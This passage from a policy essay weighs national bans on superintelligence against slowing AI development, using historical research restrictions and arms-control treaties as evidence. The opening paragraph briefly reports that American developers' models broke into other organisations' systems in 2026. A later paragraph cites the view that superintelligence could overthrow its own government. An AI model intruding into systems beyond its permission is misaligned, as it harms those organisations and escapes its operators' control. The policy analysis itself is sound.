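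A critic could accept all this and still doubt that American developers are careful enough, since their own models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026. Displacement is also a problem for Amodei's plan to slow frontier AI development by law. If American developers worked at half speed while their rivals did not slow down, a 6-month lead would disappear in 12 months. Amodei wants to avoid this by keeping export controls and seeking coordination with China. But supporters of a ban can ask for the same measures, so he needs another reason to think that slowing is feasible and stopping is not. He could reasonably answer that slowing gives those measures more time to work before the lead is gone.

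ControlAI distinguishes superintelligence from its precursors, the things developers need to build it, such as chips, data centers and existing AI systems. Leahy and Alfour think it is good for a country to ban superintelligence even if no other country does. They think the country would lose nothing it could have used safely, because nobody could control such a system and it might overthrow the government of the country that built it. Their argument resembles the case in which each attempt adds its own danger.

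However, they oppose a domestic ban on new data centers, which they call "unilateral disarmament". Armies, scientists and businesses all use precursors, so a country that gave them up would become weaker while its adversaries continued. The ban also might not prevent superintelligence, because companies could build abroad or do more with their existing data centers. Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, that training a model equivalent to GPT-2 now costs about $73, compared with perhaps $43,000 originally. They would restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first.

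By this reasoning, the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill is sensible, but its pause on all work above 10<sup>25</sup> operations looks more like disarmament, since it would also stop many systems that are far from superintelligent. A country that planned to keep improving its models and stop just before superintelligence would have to recognize that point in advance, which is difficult, and its rivals would have to believe that it intended to stop. Anyone who thinks a government could control superintelligence will also reject the idea that a country loses nothing by giving it up.

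Other supporters of a ban think that stopping first could persuade other countries to stop. Joy called the American renunciation of biological weapons "a shining example", and countries agreed on a treaty banning such weapons three years after the renunciation. A country that has already banned superintelligence is hard to accuse of using negotiations to hold its rivals back. Its ban is also more convincing than a speech about the dangers of AI, because the country has given up something valuable. Each government might therefore become more confident that the other would stop, and by the earlier calculation, a government already worried about ruin would need only moderate confidence to stop too.

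An American ban might remove one obstacle to an agreement with China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs suggests that China is unwilling to pause while American firms are ahead. If so, it might become more willing once it had caught up. But by then Americans might be less willing to keep their ban, particularly if China had not slowed down.

Leahy and Alfour consider it a leap of faith to restrict precursors and hope that adversaries will do the same. A country that gives something up before negotiations also has less to offer during them. Congress could reduce this problem with a moratorium that expired after, say, a year unless other countries had adopted similar rules. This would limit the harm if they did not, though it would also give a rival that wanted to race a reason to wait out the year.

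Sanders thinks the danger is too great for this kind of caution. Common Dreams (2026) reported that he compared AI companies to a driver speeding toward a cliff, who should brake instead of slowing down a little. The comparison works if braking makes the driver safe. But superintelligence built by someone else could still be disastrous for everyone, so stopping alone would help only if it gained useful time or persuaded others to stop. The example of biological weapons is also less encouraging than Joy suggests. The United States gave up little by renouncing them because it already had nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly expanded its biological weapons program.

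## What national restrictions did to other dual-use research

Supporters and critics of an AI ban both point to earlier restrictions on research. Supporters mention the biologists who paused some genetic engineering in 1974. Critics mention encryption, which spread around the world despite US export rules. People often call all of these bans, but they worked in very different ways:

- A funding limit withholds public money. Scientists can continue if someone else pays.
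- A criminal ban forbids the work whoever pays for it, and offenders can go to prison.
- An export control leaves people free to do the work at home.
- A voluntary halt depends on scientists' agreement and has no legal penalty.

The difference matters for AI because private companies pay for most frontier research, so a limit on public funding that stopped a university virologist would hardly affect OpenAI.

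### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria DNA from tumor viruses or new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The request was not legally binding, but laboratories in the United States and Western Europe appear to have followed it.

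The short halt ended in February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace it with precautions that depended on the risk. Researchers could do most experiments if they used suitable safety equipment or bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. NIH turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. They applied to institutions that received NIH money, so a private company without it could legally ignore them. NIH later approved the engineered bacteria in *Heckler* under these guidelines.

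Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted more than the guidelines required. Harvard planned a laboratory there for some of the riskier experiments, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected. In July 1976 the city council called for a three-month halt to such work and later extended it. A review board of local residents, none of them molecular biologists, questioned scientists for months and then recommended letting the research proceed with extra precautions. The council wrote the precautions into law in February 1977, after a seven-month halt.

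The NIH guidelines pushed at least one important experiment abroad. In *Invisible Frontiers* (1987), the journalist Stephen Hall describes how Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, England, in 1978 to try to clone the human insulin gene. The guidelines required stricter containment for human DNA than the group had at home. A rival team in California, which included the start-up Genentech, avoided most of the restrictions by building the gene from chemicals, and it succeeded first.

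NIH relaxed its guidelines considerably from 1979 on, as the accidents people had feared did not happen. Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. The two halts did not do the field much lasting harm, but they were not a severe test of restraint either, because scientists expected to resume their work soon. The 1974 halt also did not restrain the Soviet Union's secret weapons program, which later used genetic engineering.

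### Embryonic stem cells

President George W. Bush's policy of August 2001 allowed the first federal grants for work on human embryonic stem cells, though many people remember it as a ban on stem cell research. The grants could only fund work on cell lines (populations of cells that keep multiplying in the laboratory) that already existed. Researchers could use private or state money to create and study new lines, but those who also had federal grants had to keep the two kinds of work physically separate. The policy lasted until March 2009, and *Sherley* was a challenge to the more generous policy that replaced it.

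*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured the policy's effect on American research. It took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells published before the policy, counted the later papers that cited them, and recorded whether each later paper's corresponding author worked in the United States. Researchers usually cite the work they build on, so a fall in American citations suggests that Americans were doing less follow-up research.

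American science might have lost ground anyway as other countries invested more. To allow for this, Furman and colleagues made the same count for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields had taken off in 1998 after American breakthroughs, but the Bush policy affected only stem cell research. Suppose that American and foreign scientists at first produced equal numbers of follow-up papers in both fields. If they still did so for RNA interference after 2001, but Americans produced only 41 stem cell papers for every 100 foreign ones, the policy's estimated effect would be a 59 percent fall.

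That estimate is for 2002 and 2003. The shortfall narrowed to an average of 29 percent for 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Some of the early fall may have come from uncertainty rather than the policy. American output was already 51 percent below the expected level in 2001, although Bush did not announce his decision until August and papers take months to write and publish.

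Private money helped the richest universities recover. Output at the top 25 fell by an average of about 33 percent, compared with 46 percent at other American institutions, and recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments also promised money, but none paid out research grants until New Jersey did in December 2005, too late to explain the start of the recovery.

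Foreign partners also helped, because an American could work with someone in Israel or Britain who had access to newer cell lines. After 2001, papers by American authors alone fell sharply, but the policy had no clear effect on papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues.

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015), however, found that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Of the 1,847 papers it counted on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010, American scientists contributed to 34 percent, the same share as for RNA interference. The two studies can be reconciled because scientists published only 42 papers in the first five years of the field, so a sharp fall in those years would hardly change a total that runs to 2010.

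Vakili and colleagues also looked at ten countries that restricted the research more tightly, most of them by making it illegal. Scientists in these countries contributed to 25 percent of papers on RNA interference but only 11 percent of those on human embryonic stem cells. Germany's share of the embryonic stem cell papers was 4 percent, half its share of other stem cell research. Public attitudes may explain some of this gap, but it suggests that a ban reduces domestic research much more than a funding limit does.

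Israel and Singapore each contributed to 4 percent of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with about 1 percent in the other two fields. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in which scientists in China, India and Brazil said that American reluctance gave them a chance to distinguish themselves.

Restrictions can also encourage scientists to look for a substitute. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's group in Japan, which also had restrictions, turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells. The method does not require destroying embryos, and it soon worked with human cells too.

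For AI, the temporary fall may be more important than the recovery. American stem cell research took about six years to return to its expected level, a delay that a country could tolerate in a field where treatments take decades to develop. The American lead over China in AI is only months, so a restriction could erase it before researchers found a way around it.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government long classified encryption software as a munition, like tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption software at home, but they needed a license to send it abroad. Officials wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

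In the early 1990s, American companies could easily get permission to export encryption products only if the keys were short. A 40-bit key has 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key has 2<sup>88</sup> times as many values, so the same method would take far longer than the age of the universe. Companies that sold abroad had to give all their customers weak encryption or maintain two versions of the product.

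In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, a free program that offered ordinary people strong encryption. It soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed code, so supporters later published PGP's code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned them back into computers.

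Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The department replied that he needed one for the program, for a set of instructions in English and for his academic paper, though it later withdrew that requirement for the paper. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), Snuffle was partly a political statement. The licensing rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which condense data to a fixed length. Bernstein showed that a few pages of code could turn any of several published hash functions into an encryption system. A ban on AI methods could have a similar problem if a harmless-looking paper supplied the missing part of a prohibited method.

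Bernstein sued in 1995, and in 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. In August 1997 she barred the government from enforcing the rules against him, but two weeks later she suspended that order during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit upheld her decision 2–1 in May 1999. The judges objected mainly to the licensing process, in which officials could refuse a license on vague grounds or delay it indefinitely by referring it to the president, with no review by a court. They did not decide whether the Constitution also protects object code, the form that a computer runs. A model's weights arguably resemble object code more than source code.

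According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion after a few months so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and Patel dismissed a revised suit in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing. The case therefore ended less decisively than people often imply when they cite it as the end of the controls, and it gives opponents of an AI ban a persuasive opinion but no binding precedent from the Ninth Circuit. Another appeals court did extend the protection of speech to source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

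The US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996, President Clinton moved responsibility for most civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which treated encryption as a commercial product with military uses. From January 2000, companies could export retail products of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, and programmers could post open-source code if they notified the government.

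Commercial pressure probably mattered at least as much as the lawsuits. Online shopping needed strong encryption, and foreign companies could supply it. A 1999 survey by Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 2000, the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard.

The controls did not keep strong encryption from foreigners who wanted it, but they probably delayed its everyday use, since most people rely on whatever encryption comes with their software. They also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including sites in the United States, into using weak keys left over from the export rules.

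PGP is a good comparison for a published AI model, because anyone can copy either at almost no cost, but a poor one for training a frontier model, which takes thousands of specialized chips. Zimmermann needed only a personal computer to write PGP.

### Gain-of-function virology

In one kind of gain-of-function research, virologists make viruses more dangerous in order to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2011, two groups altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The resulting controversy led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*), which virologists had agreed to themselves.

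In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the U.S. government paused new funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading through the air between mammals (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause did not cover ordinary tests on natural viruses, and an agency head could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security. Officials asked scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily.

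The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*. *The New York Times* reported that NIH later made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. That left eleven studies without funding, a small number for a policy that sounded sweeping.

Officials had expected to finish a new policy and end the pause in less than a year, but it took more than three. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could also last much longer than intended, because it has no fixed end date and would continue until officials had finished writing rules.

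When the pause ended in December 2017, some scientists were ready to resume. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the H5N1 groups, planned to propose experiments he had been unable to do. Applicants now had to meet eight conditions, including that no safer and equally effective method could answer their question. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch saw a loophole in that condition. Researchers asking whether a particular strain could easily become transmissible between ferrets would always meet it, because only the dangerous experiment could answer their question. An AI developer could pass a badly worded licensing test in the same way, by choosing a question that only a larger model could answer.

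The pause did not apply to foreign laboratories that used their own money. A group in Harbin, China, had published work on hybrids of bird flu and human flu viruses in 2013, so scientists elsewhere could already do such research. It is unclear how much research moved abroad, partly because people disagree about which experiments met the pause's definition. American scientists and officials have argued for years about whether it covered NIH-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, some of which took place during the pause.

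In July 2026 the government announced a stricter policy. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), it prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home or abroad and can apply to any biological agent, not only those on a list. Institutions that receive federal money must also monitor some research funded by others, and violators can lose federal support for up to five years. This is still a funding limit, but a university that depends on federal grants might treat it much like a ban on the research.

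### Heritable gene editing

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass the changes on to their own children, which is why the experiment alarmed people more than gene therapy for a single patient would have. A third gene-edited child was born the following year.

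China's health ministry had forbidden implanting gene-edited human embryos since 2003, but its rules did not make it a specific crime. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practicing medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then amended its criminal code so that, from March 2021, anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo can be imprisoned for up to seven years.

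Many other countries already prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited the practice, five of them with possible exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. The United States restricts it less directly. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for such trials, so nobody can lawfully begin one.

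These prohibitions have held fairly well. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. By the end of 2025, nobody else had publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited child. A secret experiment is possible, since it would need only a fertility clinic and standard laboratory equipment.

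Scientists mostly support the restrictions. In May 2025, three organizations for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Most couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease have little need for the technology, because a clinic can usually test their embryos and implant one without the disease. But interest is growing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up with $30 million, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company said it would not try to create a baby unless research showed it was safe.

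### Do bans always fail?

Whether restrictions on research fail depends on what counts as failure. If a single violation is enough, China's rules on embryo editing failed in 2018, but by that standard every law against murder has failed too. The claim that restrictions fail is false if failure means having no useful effect. Scientists observed the 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, prohibitions seem to have reduced embryonic stem cell research in several countries, and gene-edited births have remained extremely rare.

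The stricter standard may still be right for superintelligence, because a single developer who builds an uncontrollable one could harm everyone, while a scientist who breaks the rules on embryo editing can harm a few children. But a lone scientist would find it much harder to train a frontier model in secret than to edit an embryo.

Restrictions tend to hold when demand is weak, costs are high or professional norms agree with them. Encryption met none of these conditions, and many people got around its controls. Heritable editing is fairly cheap, but few people want it and most scientists oppose it. Demand for recombinant DNA research was strong and the experiments were not especially expensive, so agreement among scientists was apparently enough for a short halt. Stem cell researchers mostly disagreed with the Bush policy, and those with rich donors or foreign partners worked around it.

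This pattern is plausible, but five cases cannot establish it. With three possible explanations to choose from, we can easily find one that fits each case afterwards. Demand is also hard to judge independently of the restriction. When a restriction holds, people might conclude that nobody wanted the technology, when the restriction itself had discouraged investors.

Frontier AI is in very strong demand, and its researchers disagree about whether to stop. Its high cost is the main thing that makes it easier to regulate. The history therefore supports limits on large training runs, which need expensive equipment, more than a ban on publishing methods, which would have many of the same weaknesses as the encryption rules.

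### The technologies that nobody built

Famous cases may give a misleading impression of how often restraint works. Nuclear weapons are well known, but few people have heard of the 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed in the 1950s and that nobody built. Its yield would have been about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because abandoned technologies leave few traces. When people do remember one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked.

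Suppose governments seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40. If historians remembered all 60 that were built but only 10 of the 40 abandoned, they would conclude that governments had abandoned 10 of 70, or 14 percent, when the true figure was 40 percent.

Maas's examples include most of the several dozen nuclear weapons programs that states started or considered, radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Belief in a ban can restrain a technology even when no ban exists. Maas mentions that investors in England avoided mechanized sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

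A list like this can also overstate restraint, because someone who looks for restraint will also find projects that failed for ordinary reasons. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive and of doubtful use once missiles could do the same job. If 20 of the 40 abandoned technologies in the example could never have worked, abandoning them would not be evidence of restraint, and governments would have abandoned 20 of 80 workable technologies, or 25 percent. Maas acknowledges that motives are often hard to separate, and that bureaucratic rivalry or cost sometimes mattered more than danger.

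Maas is also cautious about AI. Past restraint was easier when a technology needed years of work before it produced anything useful, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI. Public worry has probably grown since 2022, but so has the money companies make from each new model, a commercial incentive that Teller's bomb lacked.

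The table compares the five cases.

| Research | Restriction | Duration | Effect at home | What happened abroad | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary halt, then conditions on NIH funding; a local halt in Cambridge | Seven months until Asilomar; seven months in Cambridge | Scientists complied, then resumed with precautions | Western European scientists joined the halt; the Soviet Union pursued secret military work | Scientists proposed the halt and expected it to be short |
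| Embryonic stem cells | US limit on federal funding | 2001 to 2009 | Output fell sharply, then recovered by about 2007 | Israel, Singapore and others gained ground; Americans found partners there | Private money was available and most researchers opposed the limit |
| Encryption | US export controls | Decades, until major relaxations in 1996 and 2000 | Legal to use, but companies often sold weak products | Strong encryption spread anyway | Copying was cheap, demand was strong and foreign firms could compete |
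| Gain-of-function virology | Voluntary halt, then a pause in federal funding | About a year from 2012; 2014 to 2017 | 21 projects lost funding, but about ten received exceptions | Foreign laboratories with their own money could continue | Few laboratories could do the work, and most relied on public funds |
| Heritable gene editing | Prohibitions in many countries, some of them criminal | Still in force | One known violation in China, which led to prison | No other publicly reported births by the end of 2025 | Demand was weak and most scientists agreed |

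## What agreements between states did without a world government

Governments have given up weapons and chemicals by treaty, and most have kept to those treaties for decades, even though no police force can arrest a state. This weakens the reach claim, which is that foreign laboratories would carry on after a national ban because nobody can compel them to stop. Some governments joined because they wanted their rivals to give up the same thing, and others because they feared losing trade or had little use for what they gave up. There have also been serious failures, including a large secret weapons program.

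### The Baruch Plan

The first and most ambitious proposal came in 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand them over to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a State Department report from that March, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own all material that could be used to make a bomb and run every dangerous plant itself. These powers would have made it close to a world government for this one technology. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

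Bernard Baruch, the financier who negotiated for the United States, made the plan harsher. On June 14 he told a UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. It began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Ten countries voted for Baruch's plan in December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

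Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because there were several obstacles, and removing one would probably not have saved the plan. One was the order of the steps. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards: their uranium and the state of their research, both secret. Baruch was asking to see both before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. Inspections were another obstacle, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed Soviet targets for bombing.

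Neither government wanted a deal very much either. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, although two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, discusses Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. China could make that objection to a freeze on AI while American companies are ahead. But the comparison has limits. Zaidi and Dafoe think the great powers' interests were more sharply opposed in 1946 than they are today, which should make an AI agreement easier. They also point out that extra nuclear weapons add little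 once a country can retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful, which should make an agreement harder.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is good evidence that rivals will refuse to set up a world authority over a powerful technology. The later nuclear treaties are better evidence on whether they need one to restrain themselves.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

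In March 1963, when four countries had tested nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. Today there are nine. South Africa also built six bombs, but dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991.

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain between two groups. Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their arsenals, but promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and not to help other countries get nuclear weapons. All other members promised never to acquire them. In return, they kept the right to nuclear energy, including the right to enrich uranium, as long as they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how they used it.

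The checks work much like an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors count and measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and look for discrepancies. They aim to notice promptly if enough for a bomb goes missing, which the agency takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At first they looked almost entirely at what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret bomb program, partly at a site they visited regularly. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, though signing it is voluntary.

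Governments accepted these inspections partly to reassure their enemies. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), describe how West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets. But the officials also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give the Soviets less reason to attack.

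North Korea is the only country that has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had made more plutonium than it had declared. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments responded with sanctions, which made North Korea poorer but did not make it give up its weapons. A determined government was therefore able to build nuclear weapons despite the treaty.

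The treaty does not fully explain why so few states have nuclear weapons. Kennedy's figure reflected his worry about what might happen, and some governments would have decided against an expensive weapon anyway. Others relied on American protection. The United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programs in the 1970s. A skeptic could argue that two superpowers acting together did much of what a world government would have done.

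The NPT's main weakness as a model for AI is that it mostly restrained countries weaker than its sponsors, while an agreement on frontier AI would have to restrain the United States and China. The promise to disarm achieved little for decades. The world had roughly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. By January 2025 it had 12,241, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Superpowers can restrain each other, since the United States and Russia limited or reduced their own arsenals through several treaties, but the last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

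The NPT is under strain. In May 2026, its members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence stating that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, which the US delegation insisted on and Iran rejected. Iran also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue.

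The treaty doesn't depend on these documents. It remains in force with about 190 members (Deutschlandfunk, *Erneut keine inhaltliche Einigung nach Verhandlungen zum Atomwaffensperrvertrag*, 2026). The attacks on Iran may damage the treaty more than the failed conference. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, but a government that sees inspected sites bombed may doubt that inspections will protect it.

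### Biological and chemical weapons

Biological and chemical weapons make a useful comparison because governments banned both, but set up inspections only for chemical weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

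The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's sponsors, but within a few years of signing, it had set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories to develop weapons. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

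Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden program but might learn the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, have to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants. By July 2023, members had destroyed all 72,304 metric tons they had declared. The United States finished last, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline. Even so, governments destroyed large arsenals they already owned, which is usually harder than promising not to build them.

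Syria broke this treaty. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It then gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that its forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Russia used its veto to end one of these investigations. After rebels overthrew the government in December 2024, inspectors suspected that more than 100 sites had been involved in the chemical weapons program, far more than Syria had declared.

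Inspections therefore limited the scale of cheating and made it easier to expose, but did not prevent it. Under inspection, Syria kept or rebuilt part of its chemical arsenal during a civil war, whereas the Soviet Union, which faced no inspections for biological weapons, built an entire industry to produce them.

### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out costly

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam that destroy the ozone layer. A country that stayed out would have benefited from the repaired ozone layer without limiting its own CFCs. To counter this, the negotiators required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and to stop buying their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

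Suppose that joining would cost a country 4 more than it would gain, but that losing all its foreign trade in these products would cost it 10. If countries with a share *m* of the world market have joined, staying out costs 10*m*, so the country should join once *m* exceeds 40 percent. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest. As a safeguard against starting with too few members, the protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

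Poorer countries also got extra time and, from 1990, money to help them switch. Every UN member state has since joined, and the treaty has eliminated nearly all production of the original chemicals.

It helped that CFCs had substitutes. Most people didn't care which chemical was in their refrigerators and air conditioners, so switching meant accepting only a difference in price and performance. DuPont, the largest producer, could also expect to sell the replacements. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites a US government estimate that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The estimate put the benefits that high even if no other country made cuts, so the United States had a strong reason to act even without a treaty.

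Superintelligence is a much harder case. A narrower system could replace it for some purposes, such as designing drugs, but a government that wants general superiority over its rivals has no obvious substitute. Such a government might also accept a heavy loss of trade to get superintelligence, as North Korea did to get nuclear weapons. Trade limits would work better on countries that want AI mainly for its economic benefits, particularly if treaty members controlled most of the world's advanced chips.

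CFCs are also easy to monitor from a distance. In 2018, scientists reported that one banned CFC was entering the atmosphere faster than it should, which they could detect without inspecting factories. Others later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted.

### Why some dual-use technologies are easier to control

Vaynman and Volpe argue that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to limit it. One is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. Inspectors have to see more when the uses look alike. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb.

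The other feature is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Nuclear plants are few and isolated, so an inspector who visits one learns little about the rest of a country's army or industry, while an inspector at a drone factory might learn much about both.

An agreement with inspections is possible only if governments will show inspectors enough to make them confident that nobody is cheating. Inspectors need to see more when a technology's uses are hard to tell apart, and governments will show less when the technology is widely integrated. When both are true, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which nearly all agreements fail.

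Space weapons are one of their examples. In the late 1970s and the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and the Soviets wanted any ban to cover the American space shuttle. Only close inspection could have shown what each craft was for, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that such inspection might reveal too much about other American systems. During the same period, the two governments limited long-range missiles, which by then looked quite different from civilian rockets and sat in underground silos.

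The table places each technology on the two scales. Vaynman and Volpe do not score CFCs, which are not weapons, and they discuss AI without formally scoring it.

| Technology | Can outsiders tell the uses apart? | Military integration | Civilian integration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Not easily | Low | Low | Treaty with inspections |
| Chemical | Not easily | Low | High | Treaty with inspections |
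| Biological | Not easily | Low | High | Treaty without inspections |
| Space weapons since 1970 | Not easily | High | High | Talks failed |
| CFCs | No need, because the limits cover nearly all uses | Low | High | Treaty that relies on trade data and air samples |
| AI | Not easily | High and rising | High | No treaty |

Chemical and biological technology have identical scores, but Vaynman and Volpe put only biological technology in the dead zone. That placement fits what happened, though the scores alone don't explain it. A likely reason for the difference is that an army needs many tons of nerve gas, which takes a large plant to make, while a government could destroy its stock of bacteria and regrow it from a single vial.

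### Where AI belongs on these scales

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell how it was being used might also learn other secrets.

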